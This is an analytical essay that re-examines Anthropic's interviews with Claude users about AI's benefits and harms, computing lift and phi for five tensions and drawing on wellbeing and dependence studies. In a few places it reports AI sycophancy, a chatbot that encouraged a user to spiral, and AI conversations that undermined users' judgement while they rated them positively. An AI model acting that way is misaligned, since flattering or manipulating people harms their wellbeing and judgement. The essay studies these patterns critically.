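Lift is the share of people who raised both the hope and the fear, divided by the share who would have raised both if the two were unrelated. A lift of 1 means that the two occur together as often as they would by chance, according to JMP's *Association Analysis Performance Measures* (2020), a help page for statistical software. A lift of 2 means twice as often. Lift is the same in both directions, so if people who value emotional support are three times as likely as the average respondent to fear dependence,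 then people who fear dependence are also three times as likely as average to value emotional support.

The second measure, phi, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables:

Phi = (P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)) / √(P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B)))

The numerator is the observed overlap minus the overlap expected by chance. Dividing by the square root scales the result so that 0 means no relation and 1 means exactly the same people raised both sides. For the 20 students in the invented population of 100 users, lift is 5 and phi is 1.

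Anthropic's average phi was 0.25, far below the 1 of a perfect match but much too large to be due to chance. With about 80,000 interviews, random variation would typically move phi by less than 0.01.

### Emotional support and dependence

Emotional support and dependence had the strongest link of the five. Anthropic did not say in the main text of its report how many people raised both, but it did say that 16% raised support, 12% raised dependence, and 22% raised at least one of them. Adding 16 and 12 double-counts the people who raised both, so the overlap is 16 + 12 − 22 = 6%, or nearly 5,000 people.

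By chance, 16% of 12% would have raised both, which is 1.9%. Dividing 6% by 1.9% gives a lift of about 3.1, in line with Anthropic's figure of triple the baseline. Phi comes out at about 0.34:

(0.06 − 0.0192) / √(0.16 × 0.84 × 0.12 × 0.88) = 0.0408 / 0.119 ≈ 0.34

Roughly 38% of those who valued emotional support also mentioned a fear of dependence, since 6 is about 38% of 16. Half of the people who mentioned that fear also valued support.

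These results depend on percentages that Anthropic rounded to whole numbers, so the 16% could be anything from 15.5% to 16.5%, and the other two could also be off by up to half a point. The overlap could be anywhere from 4.5% to 7.5%, which would put lift between 2.5 and 3.6 and phi between 0.24 and 0.44. Anthropic's published lift of 3.0 narrows phi to between 0.30 and 0.34, and means that a minority of those who valued support, between 34% and 38%, also feared dependence.

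Anthropic's phrase "three times more likely" refers to lift, which compares people who valued support with all respondents, 12% of whom feared dependence. A reader might more naturally compare them with people who did not mention support, about 7% of whom feared dependence. On that comparison, people who valued support were about five times as likely to have the fear.

Out of every 100 respondents, about 6 raised both support and dependence, 10 raised only support, 6 raised only dependence, and 78 raised neither. Only about a quarter of the 22 who raised either one raised both. The high lift comes largely from the 78 who never talked about AI and emotions, perhaps because they only use AI to write code.

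This also means that Anthropic probably did not inflate the lift by leaving out people who skipped the question about concerns. Suppose they made up 12% of interviewees. If they had mentioned support as often as other people but never dependence, including them would leave the lift at 3.0. If they had mentioned neither, including them would raise it to about 3.4, because the overlap expected by chance would fall more than the actual overlap.

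Classification errors could have made the link between emotional support and dependence look weaker or stronger than it is. If Claude sometimes missed a mention of support and, independently, sometimes missed a mention of dependence, the true link is stronger than the measured one. But the errors may not have been independent. The app developer said that talking to a chatbot while ill felt therapeutic at first, and that the chatbot then encouraged them to spiral. The first part is emotional support. The second could be dependence, or it could be sycophancy, which is not part of any of the five tensions. If Claude tended to label stories like this one as both support and dependence, the measured link would be stronger than the true one.

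### Economic empowerment and displacement

The link between hope and fear was weakest for the economic tension. Anthropic reported a phi of 0.16 but not the share of people who raised at least one side, so the overlap has to be calculated from phi. With 28% raising empowerment and 18% raising displacement, the square root in the formula for phi is about 0.173. Multiplying that by 0.16 gives 0.028, so the overlap exceeded chance by about 2.8 percentage points. An overlap of 5.0% (28% of 18%) would be expected by chance, so about 7.8% of respondents must have raised both.

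That makes the lift about 1.55, or between 1.52 and 1.58 allowing for rounding. This is consistent with the 1.6 at the bottom of Anthropic's range.

People who spoke of economic empowerment were twice as likely as those who did not to also speak of displacement, the fear of losing work to AI (about 28% compared with 14%). Anthropic wrote that people engaged with the upside of a tension are usually engaged with its downside too, but that in the economic case "the groups diverge". That wording is too strong, because the economic hope and fear still tend to occur together, though less than in the other tensions.

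### Why the lifts are hard to compare

Lift depends heavily on how common the two subjects are, so a lift of 3.0 doesn't necessarily mean a link twice as strong as a lift of 1.5. The number of people who raise both subjects can't be larger than the number who raise the rarer one. Lift is therefore highest when everyone who raises the rarer subject also raises the more common one. The overlap then equals the rarer subject's share, and the formula reduces to 1 divided by the more common subject's share.

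Half of all respondents mentioned saving time, so the lift for that tension could not exceed 1 / 0.50 = 2, even if every person who complained of illusory productivity had also praised AI for saving time. For emotional support, which 16% mentioned, the maximum is 1 / 0.16, or about 6. A lift of 3.0 was therefore possible for the emotional tension but not for the time-saving one.

Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues (2013) point out in *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* that people often judge a value against the full range of a measure, although each pair may be able to reach only part of that range. McNicholas, Murphy and O'Regan (2008) had already proposed a correction in *Standardising the lift of an association rule*, which rescales lift according to its lowest and highest possible values.

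In all five tensions, the lowest possible lift is 0, because the two shares add up to less than 100%, so the two groups need not overlap. Rescaling therefore means dividing the lift by its highest possible value. The result is 3.0 / 6.25, or 0.48, for the emotional tension and 1.55 / 3.57, or 0.43, for the economic one. These are the strongest and weakest of Anthropic's five links, and they look almost the same after rescaling.

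The rescaled number is the share of people raising the less common side who also raised the more common one. About 48% of those who feared emotional dependence also valued support, and about 43% of those who feared displacement also spoke of empowerment. The 48% is much further above chance than the 43%, because only 16% of all respondents valued support, while 28% spoke of empowerment. The emotional link is still stronger, but by less than the raw lifts suggest.

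Phi allows a fairer comparison, although it too has a ceiling below 1 whenever one side is more common than the other. If phi had been exactly 0.25 in all five tensions, the lifts would have been:

| Tension | Highest possible lift | Lift if phi were 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and cognitive atrophy | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Better decisions and unreliability | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Emotional support and dependence | 6.3 | 2.6 |
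| Saving time and illusory productivity | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Economic empowerment and displacement | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Equal correlations would thus have produced lifts from 1.5 to 2.6, which is most of the spread that Anthropic found. Anthropic cites that spread as evidence that the links do not simply come from the way the interview was built. The phi values are better evidence that the tensions differ. Phi was 0.16 for the economic tension and, by calculation, about twice that for the emotional one.

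The main text gives neither lift nor phi for the other three tensions. But if the lowest lift was 1.6, each of these had a lift of at least that much.

| Tension | Of those who raised the benefit, share who also raised the harm | Of those who raised the harm, share who also raised the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and cognitive atrophy | At least 27% | At least 53% |
| Better decisions and unreliability | At least 59% | At least 35% |
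| Emotional support and dependence | About 36% | About 48% |
| Saving time and illusory productivity | At least 29% | At least 80% |
| Economic empowerment and displacement | About 28% | About 43% |

All of these numbers are calculated from Anthropic's figures, and rounding could move them by a few points. The emotional row uses the published lift of 3.0, which gives slightly lower numbers than the 6% overlap did.

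Decision-making was the only tension in which most people who mentioned the benefit also mentioned the harm. Unreliability was a very common complaint among all respondents, so 37% of those who praised AI's help with decisions would have raised it even if the two were unrelated. For saving time, at most 36% of those who mentioned the benefit could also have mentioned the harm, because 50% of respondents raised the benefit and only 18% raised the harm. For learning, the average phi of 0.25 limits that share to about 36%.

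The right-hand column shows that at least four in five of the people who said AI's time savings are partly an illusion also said that it saves time. The complaint therefore came mostly from people who had got something out of AI.

### Experience and expectation

The newsletter essay *What do you want from AI?* cites figures from the study's appendix, where the average phi was 0.20 when people spoke from experience and 0.07 when they spoke of what they expected. The essay concludes that people find out that a helpful tool also has drawbacks for them only by using it.

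Both averages are below the overall 0.25, partly because they leave out people who have experienced the benefit and only expect the harm, or the reverse. The Israeli lawyer, who already saves time with AI and wonders whether their reading will suffer, may be one of them. The essay gives no figure for this group, although many readers probably think of an actual benefit combined with a feared harm when they hear that hope and alarm coexist.

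The gap between 0.20 and 0.07 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Phi tends to be small when both subjects are rare, and anticipated benefits were rare in these interviews. Only 3% of respondents expected a benefit for learning that they had not yet seen, and the figures for decisions and emotional support were also 3%. A similar gap would appear even if experience made no difference to lift. If lift had been exactly 2 in every tension, for both firsthand and anticipated accounts, the shares that Anthropic published would give an average phi of about 0.21 for firsthand accounts and 0.06 for anticipated ones, close to the figures in the appendix.

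The essay's other figure supports its view better. Firsthand accounts of emotional support and dependence had a lift of 4.69, compared with 3.0 overall. Anthropic found that 13% of respondents had experienced or seen the benefit and 5% the harm, so about 0.65% of interviews would include both by chance. A lift of 4.69 means the actual share was about 3%, or some 2,500 people. Around 60% of those who reported dependence firsthand also reported support.

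The lift rises from 3.0 to 4.69 partly because smaller shares allow a higher lift. Phi for these firsthand accounts is about 0.33, practically the same as for the emotional tension as a whole. But if about 3% of respondents had seen both sides, just under 3% raised both but only expected one or both of them. Chance would have produced about 1.3%, so the lift for this group is only around 2. In this tension, at least, people who had seen one side firsthand were especially likely to have seen the other. That could be because using AI for comfort leads to dependence, or because people who use it that way have more opportunity to notice both.

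## Learning, judgement and emotional support

Most respondents who praised AI for learning, decisions or emotional support had already benefited, or had seen someone else benefit. The harms varied more. People who complained about unreliability had usually run into it themselves, while those who feared cognitive atrophy or emotional dependence were more likely to expect it than to have seen it. These are Anthropic's figures, as shares of all respondents:

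| Benefit or harm | Share who raised it | Had experienced or seen it | Only expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | 3% |
| Cognitive atrophy | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | 3% |
| Unreliability | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | 3% |
| Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% | 7% |

### Learning and cognitive atrophy

Of the people who raised learning as a benefit, 91% spoke from experience, compared with 46% of those who raised cognitive atrophy. An entrepreneur in Germany said they had "probably learned more in half a year" than a university degree could have taught them. A lawyer in India who developed a phobia of maths at school had taken up trigonometry again, and had read 15 pages of *Hamlet* by having AI put the paragraphs into simple English. But a heavy user in the United States said "I don't think as much as I used to" and had trouble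 putting ideas into words. Someone in South Korea got excellent grades by memorising AI's answers, and felt bad about it.

Students raised this tension more than any other group. Anthropic published these rates of firsthand experience:

| Group | Learning benefits | Cognitive atrophy |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 30% | 8% |
| Students | More than half | 16% |
| Teachers | Not given | 24% |
| Academics | Not given | 19% |
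| Tradespeople | 45% | 4% |

Anthropic inferred from this that AI may help most when people choose to learn, and less inside institutions, where they are more likely to use it as a shortcut. Self-employed researchers and people who weren't working showed a pattern similar to the tradespeople's, which fits this inference, since their learning is voluntary.

Students reported learning benefits more often than tradespeople did, so the benefit figures don't support the inference, and the case for it depends on the harm figures. Students reported atrophy twice as often as the average respondent, but they also use AI for learning far more. Among all respondents there were about 27 firsthand accounts of atrophy for every 100 of learning, compared with at most 32 among students and about 9 among tradespeople. Relative to how much they learned, students reported about as much atrophy as respondents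 overall, and tradespeople reported much less.

Tradespeople may also have done so well for other reasons. A chatbot can't wire a house, so an electrician keeps practising the trade however much they use one. An American tradesworker with a learning disorder told the interviewer that they had always wanted to code and now could. They had gained a new skill without risking an old one. Students use AI for the same reading and writing they are supposed to be practising. They also sit exams, which makes them more likely to find out what they haven't learned.

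Age may matter too. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, combining questionnaires with AI interviews and records of how people used Claude. In 535 interviews about skills, 25% of people aged 18 to 24 said that at least one of their skills had declined, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed summary in the Chinese business press. Many people in the younger group are presumably students, so the result agrees with the 2025 interviews, but it can't separate the effect of being a student from the effect of being young.

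Over the six months, people's average rating of their own capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among 18- to 24-year-olds it fell by 0.27, three times as much. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall. It also pointed out that many young people start a course or a job in September, which could lower their confidence.

The same study suggests a different explanation for who gains and who loses. Of 125 mentions of writing code line by line, 31% described it as a new skill, 32% as something handed over to AI, and 17% as a skill that was getting worse. Anthropic suspects that beginners gain because AI lets them start programming, while people who could already program stop practising. If so, whether someone chose to learn matters less than whether AI is teaching them something new or doing something they could already do. Tradespeople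 would do well because they are probably beginners at most of what they learn from AI.

Anthropic also measured how deliberately people used AI, which is closer to the idea of chosen learning. People who used it on purpose and felt in control rated their own capability somewhat higher, with a correlation of 0.21. But 虎嗅网 reports that the link weakened once the researchers allowed for some people rating themselves highly on everything. The link could also arise because capable people find it easier to be deliberate. Chosen learning may well be safer, but these results don't show that it is. A better test would follow the same people as they used AI for both required courses and subjects they chose.

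Some firsthand accounts of cognitive atrophy may describe people other than the respondent. Teachers were the group most likely to have seen it firsthand, and Anthropic presumes that they saw it in their students. Anthropic doesn't say how many teachers took part, but if one in twenty respondents were teachers, they would account for about 15% of the firsthand accounts (1.2 of the 8 percentage points). Parents and managers may also have described other people.

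A teacher who enjoys learning with AI and worries about its effect on their pupils feels both hope and alarm, so they fit Anthropic's headline. But they face no trade-off in their own use of AI, since they could keep learning with it while banning it from the classroom. Such cases don't show that an AI that teaches someone also weakens that person's thinking.

The wellbeing study avoids this problem because it asked people about their own skills. In the interviews, 80% said they had improved or gained a skill, 29% said they had handed one over to AI, and 15% said one had declined. Since 80 and 29 add up to 109, at least 9% must have both gained a skill and handed one over. The share who had both a gain and a decline could be anything from none to 15%, and would be about 12% if the two were unrelated.

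The descriptions of new skills show more clearly that gain and reliance go together. In 69% of them, the person depended on AI for the skill, compared with 39% of the descriptions of an improved skill. Someone who can now build an app, but only with Claude, has gained an ability and become dependent at the same time. They haven't lost any ability they had before, so this isn't cognitive atrophy.

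Few people said their thinking had got worse. Declines made up 9% of the 1,221 skill changes people described. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), independent thinking accounted for 16% of those declines. That comes to about 18 mentions in 535 interviews. But people may not notice such a loss. Those who had handed over a skill or let one decline did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others rated theirs. Anthropic suggests this may be because they had begun to count AI's abilities among their own.

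### Better decisions and unreliability

Decision-making was the only one of the five tensions in which more people raised the harm than the benefit. Most people on both sides spoke from experience. Of those who said AI helped them make decisions, 88% had seen it do so, and 79% of those who complained that it was unreliable had seen that happen. A parent in Brazil, whose son had been given several confusing diagnoses, used AI to work out that the son had a different condition, already at a severe stage. A researcher in the United States got caught in "a large, slow hallucination", a series of consistent, confident-sounding answers that were subtly wrong.

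Part of the gap between 22% and 37% may arise because unreliability is a broader category than help with decisions. The benefit counts only if AI helped with a decision or judgement. But a false citation or broken code can annoy someone who never asks AI for advice, and the classifier may have counted that as unreliability.

Anthropic found that people in law, finance, government and healthcare were nearly twice as likely as average to have both relied on AI's judgement and suffered from its mistakes. Nearly half of the lawyers interviewed had experienced AI's unreliability firsthand, compared with 29% of all respondents, and lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits for decision-making. The lawyers who benefited could be different from those who encountered unreliability. But across all respondents, the two experiences occurred together at least 1.6 times as often as expected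 by chance, so some of the overlap is real.

Heavy use could explain much of it. A lawyer who asks AI fifty questions a week will get more good answers and more bad ones than a lawyer who asks five. Lawyers can also catch mistakes more easily, because they can check whether a case exists. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with a brother can't check the answer that way, and may be satisfied with one that is just as bad.

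This pair also works differently from the other two. Anthropic describes "light and shade" as benefits and harms that come from the same capability. That fits learning, where an AI that explains everything instantly is useful but might also lead someone to stop working things out. A false diagnosis, however, is a failure of the AI's judgement, and a more accurate model would give more of the benefit and less of the harm. Right and wrong answers do share the same fluent, confident manner, so people often can't tell which they have got without checking.

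The 37% is based on respondents' experience of AI models up to December 2025, so it may already be out of date. Sycophancy in Claude, which can also spoil advice, fell quickly during 2026. In the wellbeing study, Anthropic found clear sycophancy in 8% of women's conversations with Claude and 2.6% of men's that spring. By September the figures were 1% and 0.5%, and Anthropic thinks its own work on the problem may be part of the reason.

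Better models may not reduce cognitive atrophy. People have to check an assistant that is often wrong, and checking takes thought. If the assistant is almost always right, they have less reason to use their own judgement. A future survey could therefore find fewer complaints about unreliability and more about atrophy, even if people feel the same about AI overall.

Interviews can also miss harm to judgement when the person affected is satisfied. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that AI was undermining people's judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. The Decoder reports that the conversations came from one week of December 2025, the same month as the interviews, and that help with personal questions was productive in the vast majority of cases. But the people affected by the harmful patterns at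 first rated those conversations positively. If they had been interviewed that week about AI and decisions, they might well have reported a benefit and no harm.

A few respondents did notice AI replacing their own judgement. A student in Japan said it felt as though Claude was drawing the line between the two of them, and that even what the student had just said didn't feel like their own opinion. Anthropic listed this under autonomy and agency, which is not one of the five tensions. The count for decisions therefore covers AI that gives people wrong answers, but not necessarily AI that replaces their own judgement.

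### Emotional support and dependence

Emotional support and dependence were the most closely linked of the five tensions. About 81% of those who raised support had experienced or seen it, while roughly 42% of those who raised dependence had experienced or seen dependence. People who weren't working were twice as likely as average both to bring up the subject and to describe some experience of dependence. Healthcare workers were also overrepresented on both sides. They talked about using Claude for emotional support at twice the rate of other professionals, so they were not simply describing their patients.

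Many people valued AI because it was available when nobody else was. A white-collar worker in Argentina described using AI at 3am, when their wife was asleep and their psychologist was unavailable, to get through the time until the medication worked. "It doesn't replace human contact," they said, "but it helps me buy some time." A woman whose mother had died said that Claude, unlike real people, had unlimited patience for her grief, and that she had no friends or family left to confide in.

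The same qualities can draw people away from others they could talk to. A user in South Korea had fallen out with a friend and talked to Claude more during that time, because it understood their thoughts and stories well. They later called this "a stupid choice" and thought they should have talked to the friend instead: "That's how I lost that friend." A graduate student in the United States had started telling Claude things they couldn't tell their partner, and said it felt like "having an emotional affair".

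A friend may be busy, may take the other side, or may be the person the user is angry with. Talking to them takes some courage, but it is how the quarrel gets settled. Claude is available at any hour and talking to it isn't embarrassing, so it is always the easier choice, and the difficult conversation never happens. The same conversations with Claude brought the South Korean user both the comfort and the loss. The benefit and harm are much more closely linked here than in the lawyers' case, where good and bad answers could have come on different days about different matters.

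People who turn to AI for support don't always end up with less human company. A self-employed software engineer in the United States said their mother saw AI as a friend and had since become more peaceful and taken up running, painting and dancing with other people. The bereaved woman had nobody for Claude to displace. Whether someone ends up with less human company seems to depend a good deal on what they would have done without the AI, which a short interview can rarely establish.

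People who were excited about emotional support worried more about what would happen if they got it than about someone taking it away, for instance through stricter safety rules. Anthropic offers this as further evidence that the fear grows out of the hope. The interviewer had asked about developments contrary to their vision, so losing access would have been an obvious answer. But the fear of becoming attached to a chatbot was also common in the news by then, and people who had just praised a chatbot's companionship may have felt that they ought to mention it.

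### Studies that measured dependence

The interviews show who talked about dependence but didn't measure whether anyone was dependent. Other researchers have measured dependence, or something close to it, but none counted how many people were both helped and harmed.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an early study from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported on a randomised trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The researchers varied whether people used text or voice and what they talked about, then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. They also ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users.

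The heaviest users, such as the top tenth, tended to show more signs of emotional dependence and have less contact with other people. In both the trial and the wider data, most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small group had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. For the same amount of use, people who talked to the voice versions had better emotional wellbeing, and those who were lonely at the start tended to do worse.

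The trial was randomised, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the link between heavy use and dependence is only a correlation. Dependence may have led to heavier use. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without it. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old.

A later paper, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), uses the same trial to argue that people drift into emotional reliance on AI, and compares this to a friendship at work. Someone asks AI to help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who caused it, and gets a warm reply. The next time they are upset, they remember that it helped. Because AI is always available and never tired, each good experience makes them a little more likely to turn to it again instead of to a person.

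At the start and end of the 28 days, the researchers had asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. The answers changed according to what people had been talking about:

| Daily conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Any topic | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal topics | Almost no change | Almost no change |

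This is better evidence of cause and effect than the link with heavy use, because the researchers randomly assigned the topics people would talk about. It fits well with the claim that people who talk to AI about their problems become keener to do so again. There is less support for the claim that people slide into this from ordinary tasks, since the group that kept to non-personal topics hardly changed, even after a month of daily conversations. The group that could talk about anything comes closest to testing that claim, because nobody told them to bring up personal matters, and their preferences shifted too.

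A changed preference is not the same as dependence, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people's stated preferences may not match their behavior. Someone who gets decent advice from AI about a difficult boss has a good reason to ask it again. But if the paper is right that good experiences with AI pull people away from others, the benefit and harm would fall on the same people almost by definition. That would help explain why support and dependence came up together so often in Anthropic's interviews.

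Anthropic said in March 2026 that its next interview study would look at wellbeing over time, and the December study is the result. In 578 interviews about relationships, 48% said using AI had not changed how they got on with other people. Another 37% described a good or at least harmless effect: AI had made them more capable in ways that others noticed or benefited from (13%), helped them deal with emotions and understand people (10%), helped them prepare for conversations (8%), or given them something to talk about (6%). Another 7% had begun turning to AI instead of asking people for help, 4% had replaced some of their emotional exchanges with others, and 5% reported friction or distance.

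These percentages add up to 101, so Anthropic probably put each person in only one category. If so, the South Korean user would have been counted under friction or emotional support, but not both. The study that comes closest to examining how AI affects people's relationships therefore can't show whether benefit and harm coexist in the same person. It does suggest serious harm is uncommon among these users. The 7% would probably include even things few people would call a loss, such as asking AI instead of a colleague how to format a spreadsheet.

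People's ratings of their relationships did not change significantly over the six months. How long people spent on Claude.ai, how many days they used it and how many conversations they had were almost unrelated to the four wellbeing measures: life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Even the top 5% and 1% of users did not have significantly lower wellbeing, though these groups were small. Phang and colleagues found that heavy users were more dependent on the chatbot. These findings can both be true, because a person can be attached to a chatbot and still rate their life highly.

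Deliberate use was more clearly linked to good relationships, with a correlation of 0.29. Anthropic guesses that people who feel cut off may open AI by reflex when they could have asked a friend. Habitual use would then be as much a sign of loneliness as a cause. About 38% of participants said they sometimes used AI out of habit rather than need.

The study has weaknesses. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, points out that only 28% of the March group answered again in September, and people who had bad experiences with AI may have been less likely to return. Anthropic also wrote its own questions, though Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that established measures would have been fairly easy to use. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the company's conflict of interest but said the results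 matched what he had seen.

No one in that study stopped using AI, so it can't show what AI had displaced. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with 625 American ChatGPT users. They paid people to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty such services in their browsers. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood and general wellbeing did not measurably improve. The difference in loneliness was still there among those who answered a survey two weeks after the break.

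Most of these people had not been using AI for comfort. About 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants explained that without AI, they asked friends, family or colleagues the questions they would have typed into a chatbot, so these trivial questions led them to talk to someone.

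Like the Israeli lawyer, such a person probably wouldn't fit neatly into any one of Anthropic's pairs. They gain time from AI but lose company, and they don't count as emotionally dependent because they don't rely on the chatbot for comfort. They may not have noticed that they talk to other people less.

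## Saved time and economic prospects

Nearly everyone who said that AI's time savings are partly an illusion had experienced this or seen it, while most of those who feared that AI would take jobs had not yet seen it happen. People who work for themselves reported most of the economic gains, but worry about jobs was about equally common in every kind of work. These are Anthropic's figures, as shares of all respondents:

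| Benefit or harm | Share who raised it | Had experienced or seen it | Only expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Illusory productivity | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| Economic empowerment | 28% | 19% | 9% |
| Economic displacement | 18% | 4% | 14% |

### Where the saved time goes

Saving time was the most common benefit in the five tensions. An engineer in Japan, for example, can now go home earlier and have time for family. People who complained of illusory productivity described two ways these savings disappear.

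If AI drafts a report in ten minutes but the user then spends an hour checking its facts, much of the time saved is lost. An American respondent called this a permanent "fact-check tax", because people come to doubt everything an assistant writes if it sounds sure but is often wrong.

Some people report a faster pace of work. A freelance software engineer in France said they get no more rest than before: "You just have to run faster and faster to stay in place." A software developer whom Anthropic quoted in April said that project managers began assigning harder and harder tasks once AI arrived.

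Time spent checking AI output is lost to everyone. When people are expected to work faster, AI does save time, but their employer or client gets the benefit as extra work. More reliable models should reduce the checking, but they could also give managers a reason to expect even more work.

Anthropic does not say how many people made each complaint. In about a quarter of the interviews, people indicated who benefited from their higher productivity, and 10% of those people said that employers or clients were asking for and getting more work. That is about 2.5% of all respondents, or 2,000 people. The real number is probably higher, since people can complain about a heavier workload without mentioning who benefits from it.

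Someone who complains about losing time to AI may still be no worse off for using it. In the April analysis, only 3% of respondents described AI's effect on their productivity as neutral or negative, although another 42% gave no clear indication. At least five in six of those who complained of illusory productivity must therefore have reported a gain or given no clear indication. This fits the earlier calculation that at least four in five of them also said AI saves time.

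Self-employed people, such as freelancers and small business owners, were the most likely to mention both sides. Anthropic suggests that they have no institution to protect them from the new pace, so they get the gains but also face the pressure. For example, a freelancer who builds websites might now finish one in three days instead of six. At first the freelancer keeps the three spare days. But competitors have the same tools and clients soon expect faster, cheaper work, so the freelancer may have to build twice as many sites to earn the same income.

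That explanation is plausible, but institutions don't always protect people. The developer with the harder tasks had managers, and they were raising the pace. Self-employed people may also just notice both effects more easily, because they track their own hours and fees.

The time tension is an important exception to Anthropic's statement that harms in most of the tensions lean "hypothetical". About 94% of those who raised its harm, illusory productivity, spoke from experience. Unreliability doesn't fit the statement either, though cognitive atrophy, emotional dependence and economic displacement do. Counting each person once for every harm they raised, most mentions of the five harms (about 62%) came from experience, compared with 79% for benefits.

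Saving time was also the only tension in which the harm was more often firsthand than the benefit (94% compared with 74%). One likely reason is that people seldom predict this harm, and only notice it after they try to save time and save less than they hoped. The interviews may understate the harm, because people who lost more time to AI than they saved had less reason to still be using Claude in December 2025.

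### Independent workers and employees

About two thirds of the people who mentioned economic empowerment had already experienced or seen it. A software engineer in Ukraine learned to program with Claude's help and got a junior job at a company whose staff can defer military mobilisation. An entrepreneur in Chile who had owned a butcher's shop for more than 20 years and had touched a PC only two or three times started a new venture with AI.

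Displacement was the most speculative of the five harms: 78% of the people who raised it expected it but had not experienced or seen it. Still, about 3,200 people, or 4% of everyone interviewed, had experienced or seen it. One was a writer in the United States whose former employer had replaced them with AI.

Anthropic found that 47% of independent workers reported real economic gains, compared with 14% of institutional employees. The independent group includes entrepreneurs, small business owners and people with side projects. Employees with side projects reported gains most often, at 58%. An employee who works faster may get nothing extra for it, while someone who runs a business can sell more or spend less.

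The real gap is probably smaller than the reported one. Anthropic grouped people by what they said about their work, so employees counted as having a side project only if they mentioned one. In an interview about AI, people are more likely to mention a side project if AI is helping with it. The gains also don't have to be financial. Anthropic's example of empowerment is an American healthcare worker who launched an app with no experience of the software behind it, and who doesn't say in the quotation whether the app earns anything.

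Anthropic also found that the groups most excited about economic empowerment had gained the most, and took this as a sign that their optimism was well calibrated. But about two thirds of the people it counted as excited had already gained, so the two patterns were bound to look similar. A proper test would check whether people who expected gains in December 2025 later got them.

AI's economic effects were more mixed for freelancers, especially those in creative work. Among freelance creatives, 23% had benefited economically and 17% had experienced precarity, meaning that AI had made their living less secure. They were slightly more likely than respondents overall to have benefited and, if precarity here means the same as displacement, about four times as likely to have been harmed. In Anthropic's first trial of the interviewer, the displacement of artists was already one of the few subjects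 people were pessimistic about.

Anthropic wrote that the upside and downside "nearly cancel out" for freelance creatives. The two percentages can't establish this because they show how many people gained and how many were harmed, but not how much each person gained or lost. A new tool may not make up for a lost livelihood. The percentages also don't show what share of freelancers had experienced both, which could be anywhere from 0% to 17%. The visual effects artist, who lost small jobs to video generators but also uses generative tools, probably experienced both.

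The economic tension had the weakest correlation, at 0.16, partly because its gains and worries were distributed differently across occupations. Students were well above average on both sides of the learning tension, and lawyers on both sides of the decision-making one, so in those tensions occupation tended to bring the benefit and the harm together. In the economic tension, independent workers had far more of the gains but worried about as much as everyone else. Most of its correlation must therefore come from differences between people in the same kind of work.

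A second reason is that people can lose work to AI without using it, as when a copywriter's client uses AI instead. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, by contrast, requires talking to it. One respondent in the April analysis valued AI's low cost because hiring a social media manager would be over budget. The same capability that helps this person could take work from social media managers, although this respondent may never have been able to afford one.

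### Speed and fear for one's own job

In its April analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic examined who thought AI threatened their own job. Claude looked for statements that AI was already replacing or substantially reducing the respondent's role, or was likely to do so soon. This criterion is narrower than the one behind the 18% displacement figure, which could include a senior engineer's worry about junior programmers' jobs.

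Anthropic compared these statements with "observed exposure", a measure of how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. Anthropic had introduced it in a separate study of the American labour market. The calculation works roughly like this:

1. Start with the tasks listed for about 800 occupations in O*NET, an American database of jobs.
2. Keep the tasks that a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast, alone or with extra software.
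3. Count a task as covered if Claude already gets enough work-related use for it. Give it full weight if AI does the task by itself and half weight if AI helps a person do it.
4. Average the results for each occupation according to how much time its workers spend on each task.

If people in a job spend half their time on tasks that AI does alone, a fifth on tasks where it helps them, and the rest on tasks done without it, the job's exposure is 50% plus half of 20%, or 60%. Computer programmers scored 75% and data entry keyers 67%, while cooks and bartenders scored zero.

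Anthropic found that the share of people who felt their own job was threatened rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the job's exposure to AI. On that trend, the share would be about 10 points higher among programmers than among bartenders. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned such a threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

This is compatible with the March finding that worry about displacement was fairly even across job categories, because those categories, such as freelancers and institutional employees, each contain both exposed and unexposed occupations. The March figure also included fears about other people's jobs, which a teacher can have as easily as a programmer.

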